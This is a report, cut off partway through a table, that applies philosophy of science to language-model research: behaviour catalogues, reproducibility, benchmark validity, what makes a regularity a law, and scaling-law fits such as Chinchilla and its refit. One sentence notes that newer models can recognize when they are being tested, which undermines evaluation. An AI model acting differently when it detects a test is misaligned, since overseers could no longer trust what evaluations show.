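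Something similar happened when Transformers replaced an older kind of network and researchers could no longer use some of their old inspection tools. But researchers could still ask questions about the Newformer's outputs, such as whether it repeats phrases more often than its training text does, or how many examples it needs in a prompt.

Holtzman and colleagues argue that benchmarks measure performance but rarely reveal new behavior, just as performance figures for a bicycle would not show how its gears work. Benchmark scores would show only that the Newformer was better. People discovered by reading GPT-2's output that it would summarize an article if they typed "TL;DR" after it. They could test this on benchmarks only once they knew about it.

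The history of the reversal curse supports the argument. Two of its discoverers came across it while working on another project, and later researchers built tests for it. As Holtzman and colleagues acknowledge, benchmarks can still help, because an unexpected gap between two scores suggests where to look.

### The catalogues

*Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), the largest survey of early findings, covers more than 250 studies. It sorts them by topic, including branches of linguistics such as syntax and semantics, as well as reasoning, memorized text and social bias. BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of more than 200 test tasks from hundreds of researchers, labels its tasks with keywords such as "arithmetic" and "social reasoning". Both schemes classify behavior by the human skill or subject it seems to involve.

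Newer catalogues concentrate on failures. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, sampled about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models on 35 sets of questions. A language model identified the first major error in each answer and named the skill that had failed. These labels were then grouped into 17 types. Logical errors were the most common type. Researchers had rarely discussed the second most common, which was leaving out something the question had asked for.

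*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) sorts AI agents' failures by what needs fixing, such as the software around the agents or their knowledge of the task. Shallow Review's *Model psychopathology* lists research on oddities such as the reversal curse and glitch tokens, which trigger bizarre replies. It calls them "vital data for theory" and compares them to aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, from which scientists have learned much about the healthy mind. In Bogen and Woodward's terms, the oddities useful for theory would be phenomena rather than data.

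These catalogues have hardly begun to pass Whewell's test for sound kinds. We can infer little else about a model from knowing that its answer contains a computation error, although Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that different families of models make different mixtures of errors.

Chang and Bergen come closer when they suggest that many weaknesses are patterns that a model has generalized too narrowly or too widely. A model that matches verbs to their subjects in simple sentences but makes mistakes in complicated ones has generalized too narrowly. One that cannot recall a fact and instead offers a word related to the prompt has applied a cruder pattern too widely. The idea connects findings from many topics, but almost any mistake can be made to fit one description or the other after the fact, and the survey gives no rule for predicting which kind a model will make.

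### Do the entries reproduce?

Experiments on models can be easier to repeat than almost any others. A researcher with the same weights, the same prompt and a record of the random choices can get exactly the same output again, which no psychologist can do with a person. But an exact repeat only reproduces the same data point. To establish a phenomenon, researchers have to change the details that should not matter and see whether the effect persists.

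One such detail is the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Biderman and colleagues report that even high-level findings can depend on it. Near the point where an ability first appears, training runs that differ only in seed can produce distinct clusters of models that generalize differently. The repeated runs in the GPT-3 experiment varied only the fine-tuning and used the same pretrained models, so the independent work on models trained from scratch is important evidence for the reversal curse.

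Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. Chang and Bergen find that models of a given size and architecture perform fairly consistently on broad benchmarks but unpredictably on particular inputs. Like the lead readings, these results have a stable average but vary individually. But a chemist can usually treat the scatter as small and random, while a change of wording can shift many answers in the same direction.

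Another problem is that companies change and withdraw commercial models. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, so nobody can repeat the main reversal experiment exactly, although researchers with the Llama weights can still repeat the part that used Llama. Holtzman and colleagues add that companies often quietly fix behavior they dislike, so publishing an effect may lead a company to remove it. They regard open models as a precondition for this kind of science. They also counted it as an advantage that models do not react to being observed, but this is less true of newer models that can recognize a test.

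Many claims about language models in general rest on a narrow sample. Chang and Bergen chose to cover only studies in English. Biderman and colleagues report that when developers disclose a model's training data, it is often at least 90 percent English. The taxonomy in *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) comes from runs of a single model, GPT-5. In a pilot study, a label for behavior outside the taxonomy applied to only 0.05 percent of runs, which suggests that the taxonomy is nearly complete for GPT-5 but is not evidence that it covers the behavior of other models.

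The field therefore has some reproducible phenomena, but its catalogues also include effects that may occur only in one model, prompt or language. Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers cannot distinguish the two without systematic studies of variation.

### Do the measures measure what they name?

A reproducible result can still mislead if the test measures the wrong thing. For example, a model might fail a reasoning test because it put its answer in the wrong format. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.

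In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem, since people disagree about what terms like "harmlessness" cover. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often could not tell whether one model had really beaten another. Just over half of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid.

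The choice of questions can also distort a result. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam designed for people without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not measure how well a model handles large numbers. The reviewers agreed only moderately on papers that two of them had read, so the percentages are approximate. But differences of opinion among reviewers can't easily explain the shortage of statistical tests.

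Combining many benchmarks does not necessarily solve the problem. Psychologists use factor analysis to look for a few hidden abilities that would explain why people who do well on one test also do well on others. Kearns applied this method to published scores of language models and found that the dominant "ability" was largely a proxy for model size. Large models do better on most tests, so the scores rise together even if the tests have little else in common.

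In his alternative model, size influences the hidden abilities, and those abilities influence the scores, with some measurement error. On tests left out of the fitting, it predicted scores better than an existing method based on scaling laws. This is encouraging, but a factor that predicts well may not be what its label suggests. The choice of scoring rule can also affect whether an ability seems to appear suddenly.

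The field thus has shared tests but often lacks sound shared measures, which makes it weaker on the second mark than on the first.

### What thermometers suggest

Researchers seem to need a theory of reasoning to measure it, and measurements of it to develop a theory. Makers of thermometers faced the same circular problem. To check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they already needed a thermometer they could trust.

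In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how they solved this problem. People began with the sensation of heat, which was reliable enough to show that liquid in a tube rose roughly as things got hotter. The instruments then proved more consistent than sensation, so people used them to correct it. To put numbers on the scale, instrument makers needed fixed points, but the temperature of boiling water varied with the vessel and the air dissolved in the water. The temperature of steam was more reliable, and in 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended using it.

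In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without a theory of heat, by requiring instruments of the same type to agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he varied the density of the air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. With James Joule he measured how real gases depart from the ideal, which allowed physicists to correct the air thermometer. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start with an imperfect standard and use what they learn with it to improve the standard.

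Researchers could apply Regnault's test to benchmarks now. Two tests of the same ability should rank models similarly, and rewording the questions should not change the ranking. Only about 35 percent of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities. Kearns's method is closer to Thomson's step, because it uses a known regularity about model size to improve the measurement of something else.

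Benchmark makers also face a difficulty that Regnault did not. Test questions may appear in a model's training data, and developers have a reason to train for tests that customers watch. A benchmark can therefore become invalid after its release, so researchers have to keep checking it against new ones.

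## What makes a regularity a law

A field begins to leave the natural-history stage when it finds regularities that predict new cases. Researchers who study language models have found some and call several of them laws. Calling a regularity a law suggests that it will hold for future models as well as past ones, so we need to know what justifies the name.

### The traditional view

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), philosophers largely agreed for much of the twentieth century that laws of nature are true, contingent, universal statements that support counterfactuals. A contingent statement is one that logic alone does not make true, unlike "all bachelors are unmarried". A universal statement has no exceptions. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in other circumstances, such as "if she had let go of the stone, it would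 have fallen".

Supporting counterfactuals is the hardest condition to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* illustrates it by comparing two statements: no gold sphere is a mile or more across, and no uranium sphere is a mile or more across.

The statements "no ball of gold is a mile wide" and "no ball of uranium is a mile wide" are both contingent and, as far as anyone knows, true everywhere. But nothing would stop someone with enough gold from making a mile-wide ball of it, whereas a chain reaction would destroy a ball of uranium long before it got that big. The statement about gold is therefore only accidentally true, while the one about uranium is arguably a law.

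This sorts the two examples correctly, but we know what would happen to the uranium only because we already accept certain laws. David Lewis offered a definition that avoids this circularity. Many true systems of axioms could describe everything that ever happens. Adding axioms makes a system stronger (more informative) but less simple. Lewis held that the laws are the statements that belong to the system with the best balance of simplicity and strength. The uranium statement plausibly follows from quantum theory and the nature of uranium. The gold statement would need its own axiom, which would add almost no information.

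One objection is that what counts as simple may depend on human interests. Another is that Lewis's definition counts too many regularities as laws. The planets orbit the sun in nearly the same plane, and adding this fact to the system would convey a lot while making it only slightly more complex, but the fact is a result of how the solar system formed.

Dewar and Weatherall (2026), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, object that views like Lewis's cannot make sense of experiments. Experimenters create circumstances that have never existed before and expect the laws to hold there too. Dewar and Weatherall argue that nothing justifies this expectation if laws only summarize what happens. Lewis's defenders can reply that experiments and their results are part of what the laws summarize. This explains how a law can be true of an experiment, but not why anyone should have trusted the law beforehand.

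Researchers cannot use Lewis's definition to tell whether a formula that fits last year's data is a law, because that would require a complete record of the facts, which nobody has.

### Laws with exceptions

Few generalizations in biology or economics meet the traditional conditions. The Hardy-Weinberg law in genetics is an example. If a gene has two variants with frequencies *p* and *q*, the law gives the shares of the next generation that carry two copies of one, one of each, and two copies of the other:

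*p*², 2*pq*, *q*²

With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.4, the shares are 36, 48 and 16 percent. These shares hold only if mating is random, nobody enters or leaves the population, the gene does not mutate, and neither variant helps its carriers survive or reproduce. Real populations rarely meet all of these conditions.

Some philosophers concluded that biology has no laws. According to Sober's *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, John Beatty's main reason is that evolution is full of contingency. The rules of inheritance themselves evolved, and they could have evolved differently. Brandon, in *Does Biology Have Laws?*, agrees that biology's regularities are contingent but argues that they still have a limited range of necessity.

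Others keep the word "law" but qualify it. A ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") law is a generalization that holds only when other conditions are equal or normal. In economics, for example, a rise in demand raises the price of a good, other things being equal.

Critics charge that such laws are either false or empty. Consider the rule that a metal bar lengthens in proportion to its temperature:

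Δ*L* = *k* *L*₀ Δ*T*

Here *L*₀ is the bar's original length, Δ*T* the change in temperature and *k* a constant for the metal. A ten-meter steel bar heated by 50 °C should grow by about 6 millimeters. It won't if someone is hammering on its ends, so the rule is false without a qualification. Adding "unless someone is hammering" isn't enough, because the list of possible disturbances has no end. If we instead add "unless something interferes", the rule may become trivially true, because any exception could be counted as interference.

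Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey tried to defend the qualification "other things being equal" by requiring anyone who asserts such a law to be able to explain each exception by some factor for which there is independent evidence. John Earman and John Roberts replied with the "law" that all spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal. A wooden ball does not conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and chemists have independent evidence of that structure. The "law" therefore meets Pietroski and Rey's requirement even though it is absurd.

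Claims about language models can have the same problem. Someone who says that a model can do a certain kind of sum, but blames every failure on a badly worded prompt, hasn't yet made a claim that a test could refute.

Kowalenko, in *Ceteris Paribus-Laws*, shows how working scientists avoid this. He examines three studies of whether smoking during pregnancy harms a baby's lungs. They measured the fraction of a newborn's breathing-out time that passes before the flow of air peaks. A low fraction generally indicates weaker lungs. One study found that the fraction fell by 0.0021 for each cigarette the mother smoked per day, after controlling for the baby's age, sex and weight, the family's income, the parents' allergies and some other factors.

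Kowalenko takes "other things being equal" to refer to the factors the researchers controlled for. If babies who matched on all these factors showed no effect of smoking, that would be evidence against the claim. The researchers are also committed to the view that, given the evidence so far, unlisted factors do not matter. They may be wrong about that, which is another reason to think the claim isn't empty.

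Experimenters don't need the list if they assign subjects to groups at random, because unknown factors then tend to balance out. Researchers who have a language model's weights can go further and hold everything else equal. They can run the same model twice with the same random choices and change one word of the prompt, whereas a doctor can't observe the same pregnancy with and without cigarettes. Strictly, though, the result holds only for that model and that prompt.

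### Invariance, stability and usefulness

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, argues that a generalization's ability to explain depends on its invariance (whether it would still hold if someone changed the things it relates), not on whether it has exceptions.

When a barometer falls, a storm often follows, because low air pressure causes both. Suppose someone repeatedly fixes the needle at a high or low reading chosen at random. This will not affect the storms, so the correlation will disappear. Woodward calls such a change an intervention, meaning a change to one variable that can affect another only through the first. The rule linking barometers to storms is useful for forecasting, but it is not invariant under interventions on the barometer.

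A rule can pass this test without being anything like a traditional law. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give the example of a plant whose height *Y* depends on the water *X*₁ and fertilizer *X*₂ it receives:

*Y* = *a*₁*X*₁ + *a*₂*X*₂ + *U*

where *U* stands for unknown sources of error. The formula correctly predicts what a little more water would do, so it explains something. But it fails if the gardener pours on the whole season's water on the last day. A formula that included the water for each week would hold under more interventions, and a theory of the plant's physiology would presumably hold under more still.

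Invariance therefore comes in degrees. Galileo found that on the earth an object falls *h* = 4.9*t*² meters in *t* seconds, so a drop of 20 meters takes about 2 seconds. On Mars the same drop takes about 3.3 seconds. Newton's theory covers both cases because it includes the planet's mass and radius as variables. Hitchcock and Woodward think that perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation is to show how the outcome depends on something that an earlier rule treated as background.

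Lange (2013), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, defends the ceteris-paribus qualification. Someone who claims she can run a four-minute mile but after each failure adds "except on this track" or "except on sunny Tuesdays" has committed herself to nothing. Scientists differ from this runner because their training teaches them which disturbances count. An economist need not mention that a comet might destroy all life on earth before prices can respond to supply, because such events are too rare to matter for economics.

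For Lange, a set of statements is a set of laws for a science if they would all remain true under every supposition that interests that science and is consistent with them, a property he calls stability. He argues that the ecologists' rule that larger islands hold more species would still have held if birds had organs that weakened gravity, which the laws of physics forbid. The rule might have failed if the earth had no magnetic field, which those laws allow. Lange's response to the second case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ceteris Paribus Laws* describes as pragmatic, is that the rule can still be a law for the purposes of island ecology.

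A field could protect any rule by losing interest in its counterexamples, so Lange's account is safest when researchers say in advance which conditions they care about. This is hard to do in the study of language models because different people care about different conditions. A company that sells a chatbot may care only about ordinary use, while a safety researcher cares most about the unusual prompts that break it. The same regularity could then be stable for the company and unstable for the researcher.

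In *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, Mitchell wants to replace the division between laws and accidents with a comparison of generalizations by their stability, their strength and how far they abstract from detail. In *Pragmatic Laws*, she judges generalizations by how people can use them, above all as grounds for expectations. Mendel's rules of inheritance would count as laws, even though they are products of evolution, because breeders can rely on them.

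Woodward replies in *Law and Explanation in Biology* that invariance is the kind of stability that matters. A barometer's reading, for example, predicts storms in many places and seasons, but changing the reading doesn't prevent a storm. Mitchell's standard is enough for a developer who only needs to forecast how the next model will score, but one who wants to change a model's behavior needs Woodward's.

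### Do even physical laws describe real situations?

Nancy Cartwright argued that physics has the same trouble with exceptions. According to Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

But bodies can also carry electric charge. Two protons repel each other electrically about 10³⁶ times as strongly as they attract each other by gravity, so the law is very wrong as a description of the total force between them. We can make it true by restricting it to bodies on which no other force acts. Then it applies to hardly anything, and physicists could not use it, as they do now, to explain ordinary situations in which several forces act. Cartwright concluded that laws describe the causal powers of things rather than exceptionless patterns in what happens.

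A natural reply is that Newton's law gives one contribution to the force, and physicists work out the electrical contribution separately and add the two. This reply works only because physicists have a rule for combining forces.

Researchers who study language models usually have no rule for how a model's tendencies combine. They may know that a model tends to follow instructions and tends to refuse dangerous requests, but they cannot predict from either tendency what it will do with a dangerous instruction in an unfamiliar form. Even a well-established tendency may therefore be of little use for predicting behavior when it competes with others.

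### Species, planets and chips

The ecologists' rule about islands is usually called the species-area law:

*S* = *c* *A*ᶻ

The species-area relationship is *S* = *cA*ᶻ, where *S* is the number of species on an island, *A* is its area, and *c* and *z* are constants. With *z* = 0.25, an island ten times as large has 10⁰·²⁵ ≈ 1.8 times as many species. An island would have to shrink to a sixteenth of its size to lose half its species.

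The relationship keeps the same shape across kinds of animal and groups of islands, but its constants differ. A value of *z* that fits the birds of one archipelago may be wrong for the beetles of another, so the formula predicts little about a new group of islands until someone has counted the species on a few of them.

The rule has also held in an experiment. In the 1970s the ecologist Daniel Simberloff cut away parts of small mangrove islands off Florida and found that the number of species of insects and other arthropods fell. This is better evidence than a survey, because large islands usually differ from small ones in other ways too, such as having more kinds of habitat.

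The Titius-Bode rule looked more exact. The German astronomers Johann Titius and Johann Bode published it in the 1760s and 1770s. In units of the earth's distance from the sun, the planets' distances are roughly

*a* = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

with *n* = 0 for Venus, 1 for the earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury needs a special exemption, because its distance is simply the 0.4.

| Body | Rule | Actual distance | Known when the rule appeared? |
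|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 | yes |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | yes |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 | yes |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | yes |
| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 | no (1801) |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | yes |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.5 | yes |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 | no (1781) |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 | no (1846) |

Astronomers found Uranus within about 2 percent of the distance the rule predicted. The rule also had an empty position between Mars and Jupiter, and Ceres, now classed as a dwarf planet, orbits almost exactly there. After these two correct predictions, the rule failed for Neptune, which is closer to the sun than predicted by nearly nine times the distance from the earth to the sun.

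In hindsight, astronomers had reasons to be cautious about the Titius-Bode rule. It used three numbers and an exemption chosen to fit six planets whose distances from the Sun grow fairly steadily, and many other formulas would have fitted about as well. Astronomers also could not explain why the rule should hold, so they could not tell where it would stop holding. It failed for Neptune, whereas Kepler's third law held.

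Moore's law is a trend that people worked to keep going. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Doubling that number every two years gives 77 billion by 2021, and Apple's M1 Max chip of that year had 57 billion. After fifty years, the forecast was within a factor of 1.4.

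But the number of transistors on a chip does not rise just because time passes. From the 1990s, the industry published roadmaps of the improvements it would need to stay on schedule and when it would need them, and companies planned their spending around these roadmaps. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up the pace took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. If the companies had halved their research in 1990, the doublings would very probably have slowed.

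In Woodward's terms, Moore's law relates the number of transistors to the date, and nobody can intervene on the date. It leaves out the variables that people could change, such as money and research. A chart of benchmark scores against the release dates of language models has the same weakness. It may forecast well for years, but it can't be used to work out what would happen if developers spent less.

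### Why a straight line proves little

The species-area law is a power law, which means that one quantity is proportional to another raised to a fixed power. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log *S* = log *c* + *z* log *A*

On a log-log plot, where both axes have logarithmic scales, this is a straight line with slope *z*. Researchers in many fields therefore plot their data this way and report a power law when they see a line.

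A line is weak evidence because other curves also look nearly straight over a limited range. Suppose that an island of one square kilometer has 10 species and that *z* is 0.25. Compare the power law with a rival formula, which ecologists have also used:

*S* = 10 *A*⁰·²⁵ and *S* = 10 + 7.8 log₁₀ *A*

Between 1 and 10 square kilometers, where the data lie, the power law and its rival never differ by more than about 4 percent, and species counts are seldom that precise. The choice between them matters mostly for predictions beyond that range. At 10,000 square kilometers, the power law gives 100 species and the rival gives 41.

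A common rule of thumb is to trust a power law only if the line on a log-log plot stays straight while both quantities grow at least a hundredfold. This is hard to satisfy when the exponent is small. With *z* = 0.25, the area must grow a hundred million times for the number of species to grow a hundredfold.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, studied the related problem of how often values of different sizes occur. Many people believed, for instance, that city sizes follow a power law, with a few very large cities and many small towns. Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 values from a power law and two other distributions, and all three looked roughly straight on a log-log plot. The usual method of fitting a line could also badly misestimate the exponent. On artificial data with a true exponent of 2.5, some versions gave 1.5 or less.

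They proposed a stricter procedure, in which a researcher fits a power law to the data and then has a computer generate many artificial data sets from it. The researcher counts how many of these stray further from their own best-fit power law than the real data do from theirs, and rejects the power law if no more than a tenth do. Otherwise, the researcher compares it with rival formulas to see which makes the data more probable.

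"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" tested 24 data sets that people had thought followed power laws. It ruled out a power law for seven, including the sizes of wildfires and the strength of earthquakes. A power law remained possible for the other 17, but the evidence was convincing for only one, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. For most of the others, another curve, the log-normal, was about as plausible.

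These tests do not apply directly to the species-area law, which relates two quantities. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* distinguishes such laws from power laws that describe how often values occur. But the lesson about rival formulas still applies. Clauset and colleagues warn that formulas which are indistinguishable within the data can lead to very different conclusions about large, rare events. Extending a fitted line far beyond the measurements carries the same risk.

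### Four grades of regularity

The cases above suggest a scale with four grades. The scale is this report's own, but it draws heavily on Hitchcock and Woodward's idea that invariance comes in degrees. Each grade describes a single regularity, whereas the five marks in the second section describe a whole field.

| Grade | What researchers can claim | A test they can run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Summary of past cases | The rule fits the cases on record. | Fit the rule and its simplest rivals to the same data. See whether it fits within the measurement error, and better than they do. |
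| 2. Predictive regularity | The rule also fits cases that played no part in choosing it. | Publish the rule, a margin of error and predictions for new cases, some of them well outside the old range. Then measure. |
| 3. Invariant generalization | The rule still holds when someone changes its variables or the background conditions. | Change one variable by an intervention and compare the result with the prediction. Then vary the background and record where the rule breaks. |
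| 4. Explained law | The rule follows from assumptions that have support of their own. | Derive the rule, and work out from the same assumptions where it should fail. Then test it there. |

The statement about gold spheres is at the first grade. Moore's law reached the second grade and stayed there for decades. The Titius-Bode rule reached the second grade when Uranus and Ceres turned out to orbit near the distances it predicted, but lost it when Neptune did not, so a grade can be provisional. Balmer's formula for the lines of hydrogen was a predictive regularity for 28 years before Bohr explained it.

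The species-area law is harder to grade. Simberloff's islands support the third grade for the claim that a smaller area means fewer species, but they provide much weaker support for the exact formula, whose constants ecologists usually have to refit for each group of islands. A regularity can thus have a higher grade in a vague form than in a precise one, so anyone who assigns a grade should say which form they mean.

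Every grade above the first also needs a specified range of conditions under which it holds. Galileo's rule is invariant under changes in height, as long as the height is small compared with the earth's radius, but not under a change of planet. This does not make it a bad rule, since its users know when it no longer holds.

The third test is unusually practical for language models, at least for people who can afford to train them. A researcher can train the same model on different data or with a different objective, whereas an astronomer cannot move a planet to test Kepler's laws. In the reversal curse experiments, researchers made such changes, and the failure persisted across model families but often disappeared when the objective changed. The corrected claim, which covers only next-token training, therefore reaches the third grade within the range of models tested. The proof for a simplified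 model is a start on the fourth.

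## Scaling laws for training loss

Scaling laws for the loss are the most exact regularities that researchers have found in language models. The loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, training text or compute. Unlike Moore's law, these laws relate the outcome to quantities that an experimenter can set, so researchers can test them much more severely.

### Three rounds of measurement

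Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error depends on the amount of training data. Working at the Chinese company Baidu, they took samples of a data set, each about twice as large as the last, and looked for the best network they could train on each. They did this for translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition, using about fifty years of processor time. In all four fields the error followed a power law:

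error = *k*/*m*ᵇ

Here *m* is the amount of data, and *k* and *b* are constants. In most earlier theory, *b* was 0.5 or 1, but the measured values lay between 0.07 and 0.35. The smaller *b* is, the more data it takes to halve the loss. For images, where *b* was 0.35, halving the loss takes about 7 times as much data. For models that predict whole words, *b* was 0.066, and halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much.

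Better networks lowered the curve but did not make it steeper. Two quite different designs had almost exactly the same exponent when predicting words. For models that predict single letters, a better optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) cut the loss by about 5 percent but changed the exponent only from 0.094 to 0.095.

*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) pointed out that such results could not be used to predict how well a particular model would do, and set out to predict error from model size and data size together. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, then did this for Transformers over a far wider range. They trained models with 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found that loss follows a separate power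 law for each of model size, data size and compute, which holds when the other two are plentiful.

| What limits the model | Exponent | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20% |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | 11% |

The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas with no terms for its individual molecules. They hoped for a theory from which the formulas could be derived, as the gas law can be derived from statistical mechanics. They also calculated that two of the laws would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, so at least one had to fail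 by then. They thought this estimate could be off by about a factor of ten.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. According to Kaplan and colleagues, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They analyzed the results in three ways and concluded each time that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the compute.

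To test this on a large model, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6 percent right and Gopher 60 percent. But when the two models wrote text without a prompt, Chinchilla's was no less toxic than Gopher's.

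### The loss formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their measurements in one formula:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data.

- *E* is the floor, the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. Several words can follow "I like my coffee with cream and", and no model can know which one the writer chose. *E* should therefore equal the entropy of the text, its average remaining uncertainty per token.
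- *A*/*N*ᵃ is the penalty for finite size. A model with a limited number of parameters would do worse than a perfect predictor even after unlimited training.
- *B*/*D*ᵇ is the penalty for finite data. The model has seen only a sample of the language and has taken only a limited number of training steps.

The published exponents are *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28, several times larger than those of Kaplan and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from the floor, which the earlier formulas left out. A power law that falls toward a floor is a curve on a log-log plot, so a straight line fitted to part of it has a gentler slope than the exponent. With Hoffmann's constants and unlimited data, the slope is about 0.11 at 100 million parameters and 0.06 at a billion. Kaplan's 0.076 lies between them. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) fitted published results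 for six other language models with and without a floor. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by a factor of nearly two and made the fit much worse.

### One model, two sets of constants

The formula can be applied to Chinchilla itself, with *N* = 70 billion and *D* = 1.4 trillion. The published constants give

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/*D*⁰·²⁸ ≈ 1.94

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to check these constants. They did not have the original measurements, so they read 240 of them off a published chart by the positions and colors of its dots. Their own fit gives

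*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*⁰·³⁴⁷⁸ + 2085.43/*D*⁰·³⁶⁵⁸ ≈ 1.97

The totals differ by about 2 percent, but the parts differ much more.

| Part of Chinchilla's loss | Published constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The refit is better than the original fit. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that the original fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which produced a value so small that the program stopped too early. Its margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published paper added further error. The published constants implied training a model on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The refit gives about 20, in agreement with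 Hoffmann's two other methods.

A formula can thus give nearly the right total even when its individual terms are wrong. A shortage of data accounts for two thirds of Chinchilla's avoidable loss under the published constants, but just under half under the refit. The two floors differ by more than the whole penalty for the model's finite size, so at least one of them is a poor estimate of the entropy of text. The errors largely cancel for a model like Chinchilla, but not for much larger models trained on more data. For a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the two versions give 1.80 and 1.88, a gap about twice as wide as for Chinchilla.

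The form of the equation is also open to doubt. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the same 240 points with a small neural network, which nearly halved the average squared error on points held back for testing. When they fitted a separate curve for each model size, the data exponent mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, so a single *b* is an average over sizes. Hoffmann's equation is still easier to interpret than a neural network. Its terms are a convenient way to divide up the loss, but a good fit does not show that they represent separate causes.

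### Why the two laboratories disagreed

Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so for a given amount of compute, a larger model has to train on less text. At the best division, moving a little compute from one to the other leaves the loss unchanged. This happens when

*a* × *A*/*N*ᵃ = *b* × *B*/*D*ᵇ

The best model size therefore grows as compute raised to the power *b*/(*a* + *b*). With the refitted constants this power is 0.51, so model size and data should grow at almost the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had found a power of 0.73.

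Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the updates to the model over the course of training. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run. A model stopped partway through was still making large updates, so its loss was higher than it would have been with a shorter schedule. This made short training look worse than it was.

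Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that a more important cause was how the two teams counted parameters. A language model has an embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Kaplan's team left the table out of *N* because this gave cleaner curves. The omission hardly matters in a large model, but it matters a lot in a small one. The table made up about 5 percent of the parameters in one of their models, which had 48 layers of 1,600 units, but about 94 percent in a model with 2 layers of 128 units. Leaving it out makes small models look far smaller than they are, so the best size seems to grow faster than it does. When Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's study with Kaplan's way of counting and at Kaplan's small scale, they got exponents close to Kaplan's.

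*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) studied the problem experimentally. It first reproduced Kaplan's set-up and got an exponent close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had found before adjusting for batch size, the amount of text processed in each training step. It then made corrections to the set-up, one after another.

| Correction, added to those above | Exponent for the best model size |
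|---|---|
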